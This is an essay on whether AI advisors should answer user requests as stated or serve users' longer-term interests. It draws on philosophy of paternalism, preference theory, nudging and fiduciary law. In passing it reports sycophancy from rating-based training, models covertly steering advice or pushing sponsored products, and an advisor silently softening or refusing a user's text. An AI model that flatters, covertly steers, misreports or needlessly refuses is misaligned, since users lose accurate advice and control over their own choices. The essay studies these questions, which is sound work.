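# Inferring What a User Needs Versus What the User Asks For in AI Advice

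## Requests, preferences and interests: the terms and one example

People ask AI systems for advice on jobs, money, health, relationships and other matters that are theirs to decide. An AI system that gives such advice is an advisor, and what the user literally asks for is the request. Most of the time, a good answer to the request also serves the user. When it doesn't, there is a gap, and people who build and study these systems disagree about what the advisor should do. Some think it should answer as asked, since the decision belongs to the user. Others want it to serve the user's longer-term interests even when they conflict with the request. A middle position is that the advisor should raise its concern and then leave the decision to the user. Philosophers have argued over similar choices for doctors, parents and governments since at least John Stuart Mill in the nineteenth century, and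 much of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Where a gap comes from

Sometimes a request is incomplete, as when someone types "Locate the best yoga class in my city" without naming the city. This example comes from *Tell Me More!* (Qian, He and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a set of more than 1,300 tasks to test whether models notice what a request lacks. Annotators marked the city as indispensable and the meaning of "best" as less important, because knowing it only helps to match the user's taste. About four in five of the tasks were vague, and the vague ones lacked between three and four details on average. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the tasks from examples that people had written, so these figures are weak evidence of how often real users leave details out.

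Even a complete request can be a poor way to reach a goal the person has not mentioned. Suppose a man who keeps locking himself out asks for the number of a cheaper locksmith. He presumably wants to be able to get into his house, and leaving a spare key with a neighbour would serve that goal better.

A request can also rest on a false belief. Suppose a traveller asks what to pack tomorrow evening for a Saturday flight, but the ticket is for Friday. Even an excellent packing list would not help. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), its public document on how it wants its models to behave, includes a case of this type in which a user begins a question by assuming that the Earth is flat. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

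A request is harder to deal with when it serves a passing impulse against a lasting aim. A woman three weeks into quitting smoking asks, after a bad day, which nearby shop is still open and sells cigarettes. She has left nothing out and made no mistake about the facts. The conflict is between two things she wants at different times. An outsider can misjudge which one is lasting, because she may have decided that quitting was not worth it.

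Finally, people may ask an advisor for a judgment they would want to make themselves. For example, someone whose feelings for a partner have changed may ask whether the relationship is over. OpenAI counts it as a failure if the model replies yes and tells the user to move on; it prefers a reply that helps the user think back to when things started to change. Helping this person reach a decision could serve them better than giving them even a correct answer. This is not true of every delegated choice, since most people who ask which kettle to buy are glad to be told.

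### The resignation letter

One case in the Model Spec touches on nearly all of this. In the version of 27 October 2025, a user announces being "SO OVER my job", asks for help with a resignation letter and adds that they are quitting tomorrow. The letter should be professional, but the user wants the employer to understand that they are tired of missing out on promotions. In earlier conversations the same user gave saving for a new home and having a stable income as a top priority. Those are all the facts. (OpenAI's own ruling is that the advisor should bring up these priorities before it drafts anything.)

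It matters a great deal whether the decision is settled and whether the user has another job lined up, but both are unknown. "Quitting tomorrow" could be the last step in a plan that took months, or something the user typed in anger after a meeting. If the user has signed a contract for a better-paid job that starts on Monday, the stable income is not in danger and there may be no gap at all. It would also help to know how old the stated priorities are, since the user may have given up on buying a home.

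The same short message fits most of the sources above, depending on how one fills in these blanks. The request is incomplete in an ordinary way, because the user has not given a leaving date or the manager's name. If they really want the promotion, resigning may be a poor way to get it. They may wrongly believe that their savings would cover six months without pay, or they may be acting in anger. The message does not fit the handed-over judgment, because the user never asks whether to quit.

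### Preferences and interests

Whether the user wants the letter depends on the sense of "want". Preference is central to moral philosophy, decision theory and economics, but these disciplines analyse it differently, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Preferences* (2006), no treatment yet accounts for all its uses. Three senses matter for advice.

A stated preference is what a person says they want when asked. Earlier, this user stated a preference for the home and steady income. Today the user stated a preference for the letter, and the two may conflict. Economists worry that what people say in a survey can differ from what they do when the choice is real, a problem they call hypothetical bias.

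A revealed preference is what a person's choices or clicks suggest they want. If the user had stayed in the job through three missed promotions, an observer might conclude that they prefer secure pay to recognition. But the same behaviour could also have occurred because no one else was hiring, or because the user dreaded the conversation with their manager.

An informed preference is what a person would want with full information and clear thinking. In this example, it might be what the user would choose after a night's sleep and after working out how many months the savings would last. Nobody can observe an informed preference directly, so the advisor has to estimate it, and to some extent the user does too.

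A person's interests are what makes their life go better. Philosophers call this wellbeing, which *The philosophy of wellbeing* (Happier Lives Institute, 2025) defines as what is intrinsically good for someone, as opposed to things like wealth that are good only as a means. Theories of wellbeing fall into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than suffering. Desire-satisfaction theorists hold that it goes well when the person gets what they want. On the standard version of this view, a desire is satisfied once what the person wants happens, even if they never feel anything as a result. Objective-list theorists think that at least some things are good for people whatever their attitude to them, and they typically include friendship and knowledge.

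Whether interests reduce to informed preferences depends on which of these theories of wellbeing is right. If wellbeing consists in satisfying the desires a person would have when fully informed, then an advisor that has found the user's informed preferences has also found their interests. An objective-list theorist would say the two can differ, because someone could be fully informed, think clearly and still not want something that is good for them. A hedonist would agree that they can differ, because someone could knowingly prefer a hard and unhappy career to a pleasant one. Empirical researchers often don't address this dispute. Psychologists who study happiness usually measure contentment through self-reports and questionnaires, and many of them seem to assume some hedonistic account in doing so, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

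### Paternalism

An advisor that puts someone's interests ahead of their request may be acting paternalistically. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or omitting, some act Z when

1. Z interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
2. X acts without Y's consent, and
3. X acts only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare, or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

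Dworkin regards the condition on interference as the trickiest. Lying clearly meets it, and so does withholding information that a person has a right to have. It is less clear whether a wife interferes with her husband's liberty when she hides her sleeping pills because he may be suicidal. The same doubt arises for advice, since an advisor in a chat window can rarely stop anyone from doing anything, and this user could write the letter without help in ten minutes. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader condition that requires only interference with a person's decision-making. A slanted summary of the user's options would meet that condition even though it blocks none of them.

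An advisor can meet the consent condition without acting against the user's will, because the user may not know that anything is going on. Suppose the advisor softened the complaint about promotions because it judged that a blunt letter would keep the user from getting a good reference. The user might never notice, but the advisor would still have acted without their consent. The motive condition excludes some cases that resemble paternalism. If a company has its model decline to draft resignation letters purely to avoid lawsuits, the user is no better off, but the company's reason isn't the user's good. Dworkin wonders whether "only because" is too strict, since motives are often mixed.

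Most people who write about paternalism distinguish soft from hard paternalism. Mill's example is a man about to step onto a damaged bridge. If there were no way to warn him, a soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the soft paternalist thinks we must let him. A hard paternalist thinks it is at least sometimes right to stop him anyway.

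The fullest account of the distinction is by Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law. As the philosopher Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, explains it, the hard paternalist is willing to protect competent adults from the consequences "even of their fully voluntary choices", and Feinberg is not. Interference is acceptable to Feinberg when the choice is not voluntary enough. Several things can make a choice less than fully voluntary:

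- coercion or duress
- a mistake about a relevant fact
- an emotional state unsuited to clear thinking
- faulty reasoning
- a lack of careful consideration

How voluntary a choice must be depends on how large and how irreversible the possible harm is. Feinberg wrote mainly about criminal law, where the interference is a threat of prison, but he also accepted soft paternalism in private conduct. Arneson thinks Feinberg's case against hard paternalism fails, but still uses this account of the terms. *Hard and Soft Paternalism (2018)* reviews several other ways of drawing the line between hard and soft paternalism, and agrees that most opponents of paternalism rely on some version of the distinction.

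On Feinberg's account, soft paternalism could justify interfering with a resignation made in anger or based on a miscalculation of savings. Someone who has calmly decided to give up the house to escape a job they hate has made a voluntary choice, and only a hard paternalist would interfere with it. Feinberg's test concerns the quality of the choice when it is made. Arneson gives the example of young people who take up smoking for the image, knowing that older smokers tend to regret having started. Their choice can still be voluntary enough that future regret gives a soft paternalist no reason to interfere. Likewise, "You will be sorry later" is not by itself a soft paternalist argument against resigning.

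Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist will interfere when people choose means likely to defeat their own ends, as when someone who cares more about safety than convenience leaves the seatbelt off. A strong paternalist will also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. Telling the user that quitting tomorrow would delay the down payment takes their goals as given, while telling them that a person of their age ought to care more about property than about recognition at work treats those goals as mistaken.

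### What the advisor can do

Between writing the letter and declining to write it lies a range of responses. From least to most intrusive, they are roughly these:

1. **Answer.** The advisor writes the letter as requested.
2. **Answer with a caveat.** It writes the letter and adds that a period without pay could set back the savings for the home.
3. **Ask.** It asks whether the user has another job to go to.
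4. **Delay.** It suggests waiting until the morning, and holds the draft back until the user confirms.
5. **Substitute.** It produces something else, such as a message requesting a meeting about promotion.
6. **Refuse.** It declines to help with the letter.

Every response after the plain answer is an intervention. The order is only approximate, because much depends on how the advisor carries out each one. A question that the user can answer in one word may be less of an imposition than three paragraphs of caveats. If the advisor openly offers a substitute, the user is free to turn it down. Substituting silently may be worse than refusing, since a user who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere. The advisor can also combine some of the responses. OpenAI advises its models to ask clarifying questions while starting on the work when feasible, so the user could receive a draft and a question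 together.

It is debatable how far down this list paternalism begins. A caveat removes no options. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler developed the idea of the nudge, a change in how choices are presented that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding anything. Sunstein counts reminders and warnings as nudges. He and Thaler call their approach libertarian paternalism because it leaves people free to choose but aims to promote their good as they themselves see it.

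### How chat models learn from ratings

Which of these responses a model tends to give depends heavily on its training. A chat model begins as a language model, which learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Its developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on written conversations. In a common next step, people read two or more answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developers use these ratings to train a second model, the preference model, to score answers. The larger the difference between two scores, the more confidently the preference model predicts that a rater would pick the higher-scoring answer. The chat model then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A rater who compares two replies to the resignation message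 would normally judge them without knowing whether the user quit or how things turned out. Training on such judgments can produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes the answer less accurate or the advice worse.

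## The case for answering the request as stated

A plain answer is the least intrusive response an advisor can give, and some people think it should be the rule. On the strongest version of this view, the advisor should work out what the user means to ask for and provide exactly that, as well as it can. It should not add warnings, delay or offer something else because it thinks the user would be better off. Defenders normally exempt requests that would harm other people, since those are no longer only the user's business. Their arguments concern what users know, whose decision it is, how many people one model reaches, and who might profit when a model departs from a request.

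### Knowledge

Mill gave the classic version of the first argument in *On Liberty* (1859). About their own feelings and circumstances, he wrote, "the most ordinary man or woman has means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anyone else's. Outsiders have to work from general beliefs about people, which may be false, and even a true one may not fit the person in front of them. Mill pointed out that a man can't get a coat to fit unless someone makes it to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and he doubted that a life is easier to fit than a coat. Applied to advice, the argument runs:

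1. Users know their own feelings and circumstances far better than an advisor does.
2. Whoever knows these things better will usually judge better what would serve the user.
3. An advisor that departs from a request puts its own judgment in place of the user's.
4. Therefore, departing from a request will usually serve the user worse than answering it.

The first premise may be even truer of a chat model than of the neighbours and officials Mill had in mind. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation". A model that sees three lines of text has to infer the rest from what is typical of people who write such lines.

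The second premise is weaker. Mill limited his claim to feelings and circumstances, and people often consult an advisor because the answer depends on something else. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks how much ibuprofen to take for a sore knee. They know how the knee feels, but they may not know that taking both drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding. Giving only a dose would serve them badly by their own standards.

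Mill would also have mentioned the warfarin. He thought that others may give a person reasons and urge him to act, even if he doesn't want to hear it, as long as "he himself is the final judge". He objected to compulsion, so his argument counts against an advisor that refuses a request or silently answers a different one, but hardly at all against one that answers and adds a warning.

### Authority

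Mill's argument also gives little protection to someone who is plainly about to choose badly. Feinberg (1983) pointed out in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy* that Mill showed that overruling people usually defeats its purpose, but could not show that it always does. Feinberg wanted a right that would hold even when overruling someone would do them good, and he compared a person's authority over their own life to a state's authority over its territory. States don't claim a right to intervene in one another's affairs out of benevolence, and he thought individuals shouldn't either.

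For Feinberg the core of this authority is the right to make the critical decisions of one's life, such as which career to enter and whom to marry. It has to include a right "to err, to be mistaken, to decide foolishly, to take big risks". As an argument about advice:

1. Competent adults have authority over choices that mainly affect themselves, including the authority to choose badly.
2. Many of the decisions that people bring to an advisor are choices of this kind.
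3. An advisor that withholds or changes what the user asked for, because it thinks the choice is bad, takes over some of that authority.
4. Therefore, it should not do so, even when it is right about the choice.

This conclusion doesn't depend on who knows more. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with behaviour specifications, includes a specification with much the same argument: users have to live with the consequences, so a model that substitutes its judgment for theirs "usurps a choice". But under the specification, the model should also point out risks the user may have missed, which is more than answering the request as stated.

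Feinberg defended the right by asking readers to imagine that someone had overruled them. He argued that they would be glad to be corrected if they had only got a fact wrong, but would resent having someone else's "better values" imposed on them if the disagreement was about their values or which risks were worth taking. On this account, the ibuprofen user has no grounds to complain about the warning.

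The third premise is the doubtful one. Feinberg's right entitles a person to the operation they choose, but only from a willing surgeon. A state that bans sterilisation infringes the patient's autonomy, but a surgeon who declines to perform it does not. By that standard, an advisor can decline to write something without infringing the user's authority. Secretly changing the text is worse, because the user then sends something they never chose. A defender could reply that surgeons may refuse because they have autonomy of their own, and it is far from obvious that a commercial product does. Also, if nearly everyone depended on the same three surgeons, their refusals would start to work like a ban.

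Arneson objects to how absolute the right is. On the territorial model, one foreign fishing boat violates a country's sovereignty as surely as a squadron of jets does, so Feinberg can't excuse an interference for being small. Arneson calls this "fanaticism" and thinks the right should give way when an interference is slight and the person has an enormous amount to lose. This seems a good objection to a ban on caveats, but it does less to justify refusals, which burden the user more.

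The argument also assumes that the user is a competent adult choosing voluntarily, and an advisor often can't tell whether that's true. *Adaptive Capitulation* (2026) describes how overriding the requests of users in distress undermines their autonomy and trust, while complying uncritically neglects a duty of care.

### Scale

The worry about depending on a few surgeons resembles OpenAI's own explanation of its approach. Benefiting humanity is the company's goal, OpenAI wrote in March 2026, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal on their own. They are supposed to follow a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers and from users. If OpenAI trained them to decide which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Stated in full, the argument is:

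1. A few companies train the models that hundreds of millions of people consult.
2. A model trained to act on its developer's view of the good will apply that view in every conversation.
3. No company has the standing to settle what is good for so many people, and any mistake it makes will repeat everywhere.
4. Therefore, within safety limits, companies should train models to follow users' instructions and not the company's view of the good.

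In one of OpenAI's examples, a user wants help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply provides the plan, while the rejected one first raises ethical questions. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, took a similar position when critics attacked its decision to allow erotica for adults. He answered that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*).

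OpenAI's explanation concerns the good of society, and applying it to the good of the user is a further step. That step is plausible for contested values, because people disagree about security and ambition as much as they do about politics. It is much less plausible for aims that nearly everyone shares. For example, a company can assume that a traveller wants to catch the flight without relying on a controversial theory of the good.

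The second premise has some support. In a formal model of how values spread, *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) found that values set by a developer kept pulling subcultures towards one another, even when people had little direct influence on each other. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026), a study of online advice, warns that a model's averaged responses could gradually displace the judgment of particular communities. The first result comes from a simplified model and the second is a forecast, so neither shows how far this has already happened.

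Answering requests as stated would only partly prevent models from giving everyone similar advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) examined AI-assisted entries in Kaggle data-science contests. The choices developers made themselves stayed diverse, while those they left to the model converged on common defaults. This is a reason to respect whatever a user specifies. But users typically specify very little when they ask for advice, and the model will tend to fill the gaps in the same way for everyone.

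OpenAI also writes the chain of command, including the defaults that apply when a user has expressed no preference, so its own views still reach everyone. Boaz Barak, who works on alignment at OpenAI but was giving a personal view, replies that people can at least debate published rules and change them. His essay *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (Windows on Theory, 2026) responds to *Claude's Constitution* (2026), in which Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, sets out the values it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic relies more on the model's judgment, because rules can work badly when a model follows them too rigidly or meets a situation nobody foresaw. Barak argues that in unforeseen cases models should use their judgment to interpret the rules, "rather than making up their own rules". Public rules make a company's influence easier to challenge, though they don't reduce it. Switching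 to a competitor may not help much either, since ChatGPT and Claude gave answers that were more alike than different when Barak gave them the same prompts for a lecture.

### Abuse

Salespeople have always told customers what they really need. Someone who asks for the cheapest phone contract and hears about the importance of insurance may be getting good advice or a sales pitch, and often can't tell which. The argument from abuse starts there:

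1. Developers, and businesses that build on their models, can profit when users get something other than what they asked for.
2. Users often cannot check a claim about what they really need.
3. A rule that permits departures for the user's good therefore gives cover to departures for someone else's.
4. Therefore, it is safer to have advisors answer the request.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) mentions users who reported that ChatGPT had nudged them towards buying a nutrition programme during a conversation about sushi. This evidence is anecdotal, but it shows how a commercial suggestion can look like concern about someone's diet. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) reports that language models also covertly steer advice towards their own opinions, so the agenda need not be commercial.

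OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue. A leaked earlier version of Anthropic's constitution contained a sentence linking Claude's helpfulness to the revenue the company needs, but Anthropic has since removed it. Someone who accepts the argument from abuse will welcome such promises but find them insufficient, because a user who reads a single answer cannot confirm that the company kept them.

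Yet a model can serve a sponsor while doing exactly as it was told. If a user asks which kettle to buy and the model names the one whose maker paid, it has answered the request. This is abuse because the answer serves the sponsor rather than the user, and a ban on departing from the request doesn't prevent it.

The argument works better when the request is specific, because the user can then check the answer against it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated earlier experiments on sponsored recommendations with twelve models. Adding a thirty-token instruction (roughly twenty words) to the user's message eliminated the sponsorship effect in every model. This suggests that following explicit requests can protect users, but only those who know what to ask for. The paper treats harmful sponsored products as an exception, where teaching users to write better prompts is not a remedy.

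### Interpreting a request and correcting it

All four arguments depend on the user having asked for something definite, and users often haven't. The request for the best yoga class in an unnamed city has no literal answer, so the advisor has to guess or ask. OpenAI itself wants its models to follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its letter.

Defenders reply that interpreting what someone means is different from correcting what they want. One way to tell them apart is to imagine the user objecting. If the advisor takes "best" to mean "highest rated" and the user says they meant the cheapest, the user's word settles the matter. But if the user asks for yoga and the advisor recommends running because it thinks running would be healthier, "No, I meant yoga" doesn't resolve the disagreement, because the advisor already understood the request.

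The line between interpreting a request and correcting it blurs once the advisor interprets the request by its purpose. Mill does this in his bridge case, which The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism* counts among the limits of his anti-paternalism. The man doesn't want to fall into the river, so stopping him doesn't really interfere with his liberty. Likewise, the traveller who asks for a packing list wants to catch the plane, so an advisor that mentions the Friday ticket is still interpreting the request. The woman who asks where to buy cigarettes wants them, but she also wants to get through the evening without smoking. An advisor that treats the second desire as her real one has decided for her which desire counts. If she replies that she knows all this and still wants the cigarettes, withholding the address is plainly correction, but the advisor has to write its first answer before it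 hears that reply.

Feinberg's contrast between facts and values helps in clear cases, such as the date on a ticket (a fact) or how much risk to accept (a matter of values). But "I'd be happier out of this job" is partly a prediction and partly a view about what matters in life, so an advisor that disputes it may be disputing both.

Requests for an AI to make the user's decision raise a different difficulty. In one test from *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), which measures whether AI assistants support people's control over their own lives, a user asks the model to make a major decision for them, such as whether to quit a job, and says they will act on the answer. The benchmark rewards models that hand the decision back, but answering the request as stated would mean deciding for the user. Mill would have disliked that, because he thought people develop their judgment only by using it, and that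 someone who lets the world choose his plan of life needs only an "ape-like" faculty of imitation. Feinberg's account permits it, because a competent adult may hand over a choice just as a sovereign state may vote to give up its sovereignty. Someone who thinks advisors should always answer the request as stated has to side with Feinberg here.

The resignation letter is an easier case for this view. The advisor would write a professional letter that makes the user's frustration about promotions clear, leave blanks for the manager's name and the leaving date, and say nothing about the savings or the house. Keeping the complaint polite is part of interpreting the request, since the user asked for a professional letter, but weakening it to protect a future reference would be correcting the request.

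## The case for serving the person's longer-term interests

On the second view, the advisor's job is to make the user's life go better, and the request is only evidence of how to do that. It is usually good evidence because, as Mill said, people know a great deal about their own lives, but other evidence can outweigh it. If a traveller asks about packing for Saturday and the advisor can see that the ticket is for Friday, the advisor knows something about the traveller's interests that the question doesn't reveal.

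The first view can allow for that too, but the two views disagree about the woman who has given up smoking. On the first view, the advisor should give her the address of the shop. On the second, the advisor has to ask whether tonight's craving or her decision to quit is the better guide to her interests. If it's the decision, helping her through the evening matters more than helping her find cigarettes.

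An advisor may mistake its own values for the user's interests. Many writers who have developed this view try to avoid that danger by using the person's own preferences, corrected for error, as the standard.

### True preferences and the informed self

The economist John Harsanyi set out such a standard in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). His principle of preference autonomy holds that in deciding what is good or bad for someone, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". But he also thought that people sometimes want things that are bad for them, so he distinguished manifest preferences from true ones. Manifest preferences are revealed preferences, which may rest on false beliefs, careless reasoning or strong emotion. True preferences are the informed preferences a person would have in the best state of mind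 for making a choice. He thought that when we say something a person wants is bad for them, we can only mean that it conflicts with their own deeper preferences.

Harsanyi, writing about how a society should weigh its members' wants, gave free choice a value of its own, V. If one activity would produce utility W\* and another would produce less, W\*\*, the second is still permissible as long as W\*\* + V ≥ W\*. His example was someone who reads a book for fun when they could be looking after the poor, but an advisor could reason the same way. A small gain in a user's savings may not justify taking away a decision the user wanted to make alone.

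The philosopher Peter Railton made the informed self a kind of advisor. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes the central passage of his 1986 paper, in which he imagines giving an actual person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, along with full knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. He calls this idealized person A+ and asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's actual situation. This differs from what A+ wants for themselves, because A may be lost and ignorant and need a map or a second opinion, which A+ already knows too much to need.

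*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. Getting what she wants would not be good for her. The philosopher David Enoch accepts that what people would want if they were informed is a better guide in such cases, but he thinks this undermines the theory that people's desires determine what is good for them. It makes sense to repair a watch before checking the time because there is a correct time whatever the watch shows. Enoch argues that if we correct people's desires for the same reason, we must believe that there is already a fact about what is good for them, which their desires don't create.

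Sobel replies that information has a different purpose, which is to let people respond to the option itself. Someone comparing ice creams might rinse their mouth between flavours so that they respond to the ice cream and not to a leftover taste. Rinsing doesn't assume that one flavour is correct. Similarly, facts about a marriage let the woman's desire respond to the marriage she would actually have. I think this is a good answer when the missing facts are easy to supply, but it's less clear that it works for a choice between two whole ways of life.

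### Whether there is one informed self

Sobel himself had raised that problem earlier in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), arguing that it is unworkable to identify a person's good with their fully informed preferences. The following year, the philosopher Connie Rosati made two arguments against full-information accounts, and Norlin (1995) set them out in a review.

Norlin first argues that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, and a fully informed self may care about other things. For example, if someone freely points out their friends' faults, their informed self would need empathy to understand how much this hurts. If the actual person has no empathy, they may not care what their informed self wants. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-lover would want them to.

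The second argument is that a fully informed self may be impossible. Suppose someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life normally requires being a certain sort of person. A self that could appreciate both would have to change its personality so completely that it would have no stable point of view from which to prefer one.

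Norlin doesn't think Rosati proves that such a self is impossible. He also notes that her arguments only affect theories on which the person knows everything about their options. A theory could instead be based on what people would want if they knew all they are capable of knowing, and Rosati might accept that. This weaker standard suits an advisor better. The traveller needs only one fact, and no change of personality, to see that the packing can't wait. But someone who asks whether to have children could become either of two quite different people, and an advisor shouldn't assume that there is a single informed answer.

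Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that what my informed self could reasonably want me to want is also limited by what it could reliably convey to me. If that's right, an advisor has little justification for steering people towards a goal if it can't explain why they should want it.

### Whether there are true preferences to find

Economists have raised a different doubt, which applies even to small choices. When people choose inconsistently, behavioural economists often treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without error, a method known as preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this method relies on a strange picture of human beings, in which a perfectly rational agent is trapped inside an error-prone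 psychological shell. Economists who use this picture describe the shell's psychology in detail but simply assume that the agent inside is rational.

One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. The difference seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show whether $3.12 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

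In another experiment, workers chose a free snack, such as an apple or a Mars bar, to be delivered a week later. They were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were presumably hungrier, even if the delivery time was the same. Again, the time of day seems a poor reason to choose differently, but we can't tell from this which snack they truly preferred. An advisor that called the apple "what you really want" would be adding its own judgment.

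Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two suppliers sell exactly the same electricity, we can assume customers would rather pay less, so a customer who picks the more expensive tariff has made a mistake. We can rank the tariffs by price regardless of anyone's state of mind, but we have no similar way to rank the snacks.

Defenders of purification have tried to do without the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* proposes basing purification on structural rationality, meaning whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on how an ideal reasoner inside them would deliberate. That may save the concept, but an advisor would still have to decide which of two conflicting attitudes should give way. *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* gives up purified preferences and defends another standard for judging when people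 choose badly.

### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and Sunstein propose a test that seems to avoid these difficulties. They write that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017), Sunstein compares a good nudge to a GPS device, which is meant to find the best route but lets the driver choose the destination. He calls this paternalism about means, not ends.

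The test is easy to apply when people already know what they want. Sunstein describes Luke, a man with heart disease who wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets, and who is glad when his doctor sends reminders. The test also works for people who know they lack self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and graphic warnings on cigarette packets help him quit. Sugden (2017), a critic of purification, accepts that the test can succeed in cases like Ted's, but had suggested that people don't commonly admit to such problems. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 percent agreed that they had some problem with self-control. This was a quick survey, and people who admit to a weakness don't necessarily want help with it from whoever offers.

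Sunstein's hardest case is about advice. Thomas is seriously ill and can't decide whether to have an operation. If his doctor recommends it and stresses how much he could lose without it, he agrees. If the doctor instead recommends against it and stresses how much he could lose by having it, he agrees with that too. Sunstein supposes that Thomas would be content either way. Thomas had no preference until the advice created one, so his later approval can't show which advice was better.

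Sugden concluded that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the test. The test covers few cases if it is about self-control, and is simply paternalistic if it is about hidden preferences. Sunstein answers that he and Thaler never denied being paternalists; they wanted the test to limit what paternalists may do. Even for Thomas, the test rules out any advice he would later reject. To choose between the remaining options, Sunstein would look directly at people's welfare or at what informed people typically choose. *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019) summarises Sugden's response that when preferences depend on the context, we can't use them to choose the context.

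This seems to me the most serious problem for an AI advisor that tries to serve users' interests. The advisor shapes the context with every reply, and it may get credit for satisfying preferences it produced.

### Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers

People have long relied on advisers who are supposed to serve their interests. *AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) notes that we generally assume this of a doctor, lawyer or financial adviser, but that many AI systems have built-in conflicts of interest. The law calls this kind of professional a fiduciary, which *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) defines as a trusted agent with a legal duty to act with loyalty and care towards the person they work for.

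Loyalty concerns whose interests count. A financial adviser who picks a fund for its hidden commission is disloyal, even if the fund is decent. A lawyer can't normally act for both sides of a dispute, and a doctor who part-owns a clinic should tell patients so before sending them there. Care concerns the quality of the work, which includes finding out what the client has left out. A careful doctor asks about other medicines before recommending ibuprofen, a financial adviser asks about debts and when the client will need the money, and a lawyer checks for a deadline the client hasn't mentioned. The rules vary between countries, and many people who sell financial products are not fiduciaries at all.

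Neither duty gives the professional a right to overrule a competent client. Patients may refuse an operation that would save their lives, and clients decide whether to accept a settlement, however foolish their lawyer thinks it is. So the professional model supports asking questions and giving unwelcome advice, but it's a poor argument for secretly substituting something better.

A duty of loyalty offers a reply to the worry that companies will use talk of users' needs as cover for selling them things, because it forbids doing so. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) proposes designing conversational agents as digital fiduciaries. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Designing Loyalty* (2026) recommends a duty of loyalty for companies that develop and deploy AI agents for consumers, especially in finance and healthcare. The brief found that, as of August 2026, nothing required these companies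 to disclose their conflicts of interest. Consumer Reports' *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents* describes a range of possible relationships, from mere technology provider to fiduciary.

The analogy with professionals fails in several ways. Doctors can lose their licence and their living for betraying patients, but a general chat model has no licence. Liability is also unclear, because the fault for bad advice might lie with the developer, the business that built a product on the model, or the user who left out a crucial fact. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an article by the law firm ZwillGen, observes that the law has always tied fiduciary duty to human conscience, and that the technology is changing faster than the doctrine.

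An AI advisor may also know little about the person. A family doctor has years of notes, while a chat model may have three lines of text. Memory of earlier conversations narrows this gap, as it does for the user who wants to resign. But it also makes the advisor's loyalty to the user more important, because knowing what someone is saving for is just as useful for selling them something as for advising them.

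### A formal model of legitimate help

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, try to define exactly when an AI system helps someone. They build on the capability approach of the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, which looks at what people are able to do and to be. The main parts of the model are:

- **Q**, all the ways of living that are open to the person
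- **Q\***, the members of Q that keep the person above a minimum level of every basic capability, such as bodily health, practical reason and relationships with others
- **v**, the person's considered values, which give each way of living a separate score for each of their life goals
- **M**, the members of Q that no other member beats, where one option beats another if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one

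An interaction is permissible only if it meets two conditions. First, if Q\* had any members before the interaction, it must still have some afterwards, so that the person can still live above the minimum. Second, for every option b in M, the person must still have some option b′ with v(b′) ≥ v(b), so b′ is at least as good for every goal. Meeting these conditions only avoids two kinds of wrong. To count as assistance, an interaction must either improve the person's basic capabilities, or meet the second condition and make at least one option in M strictly better by the person's own values.

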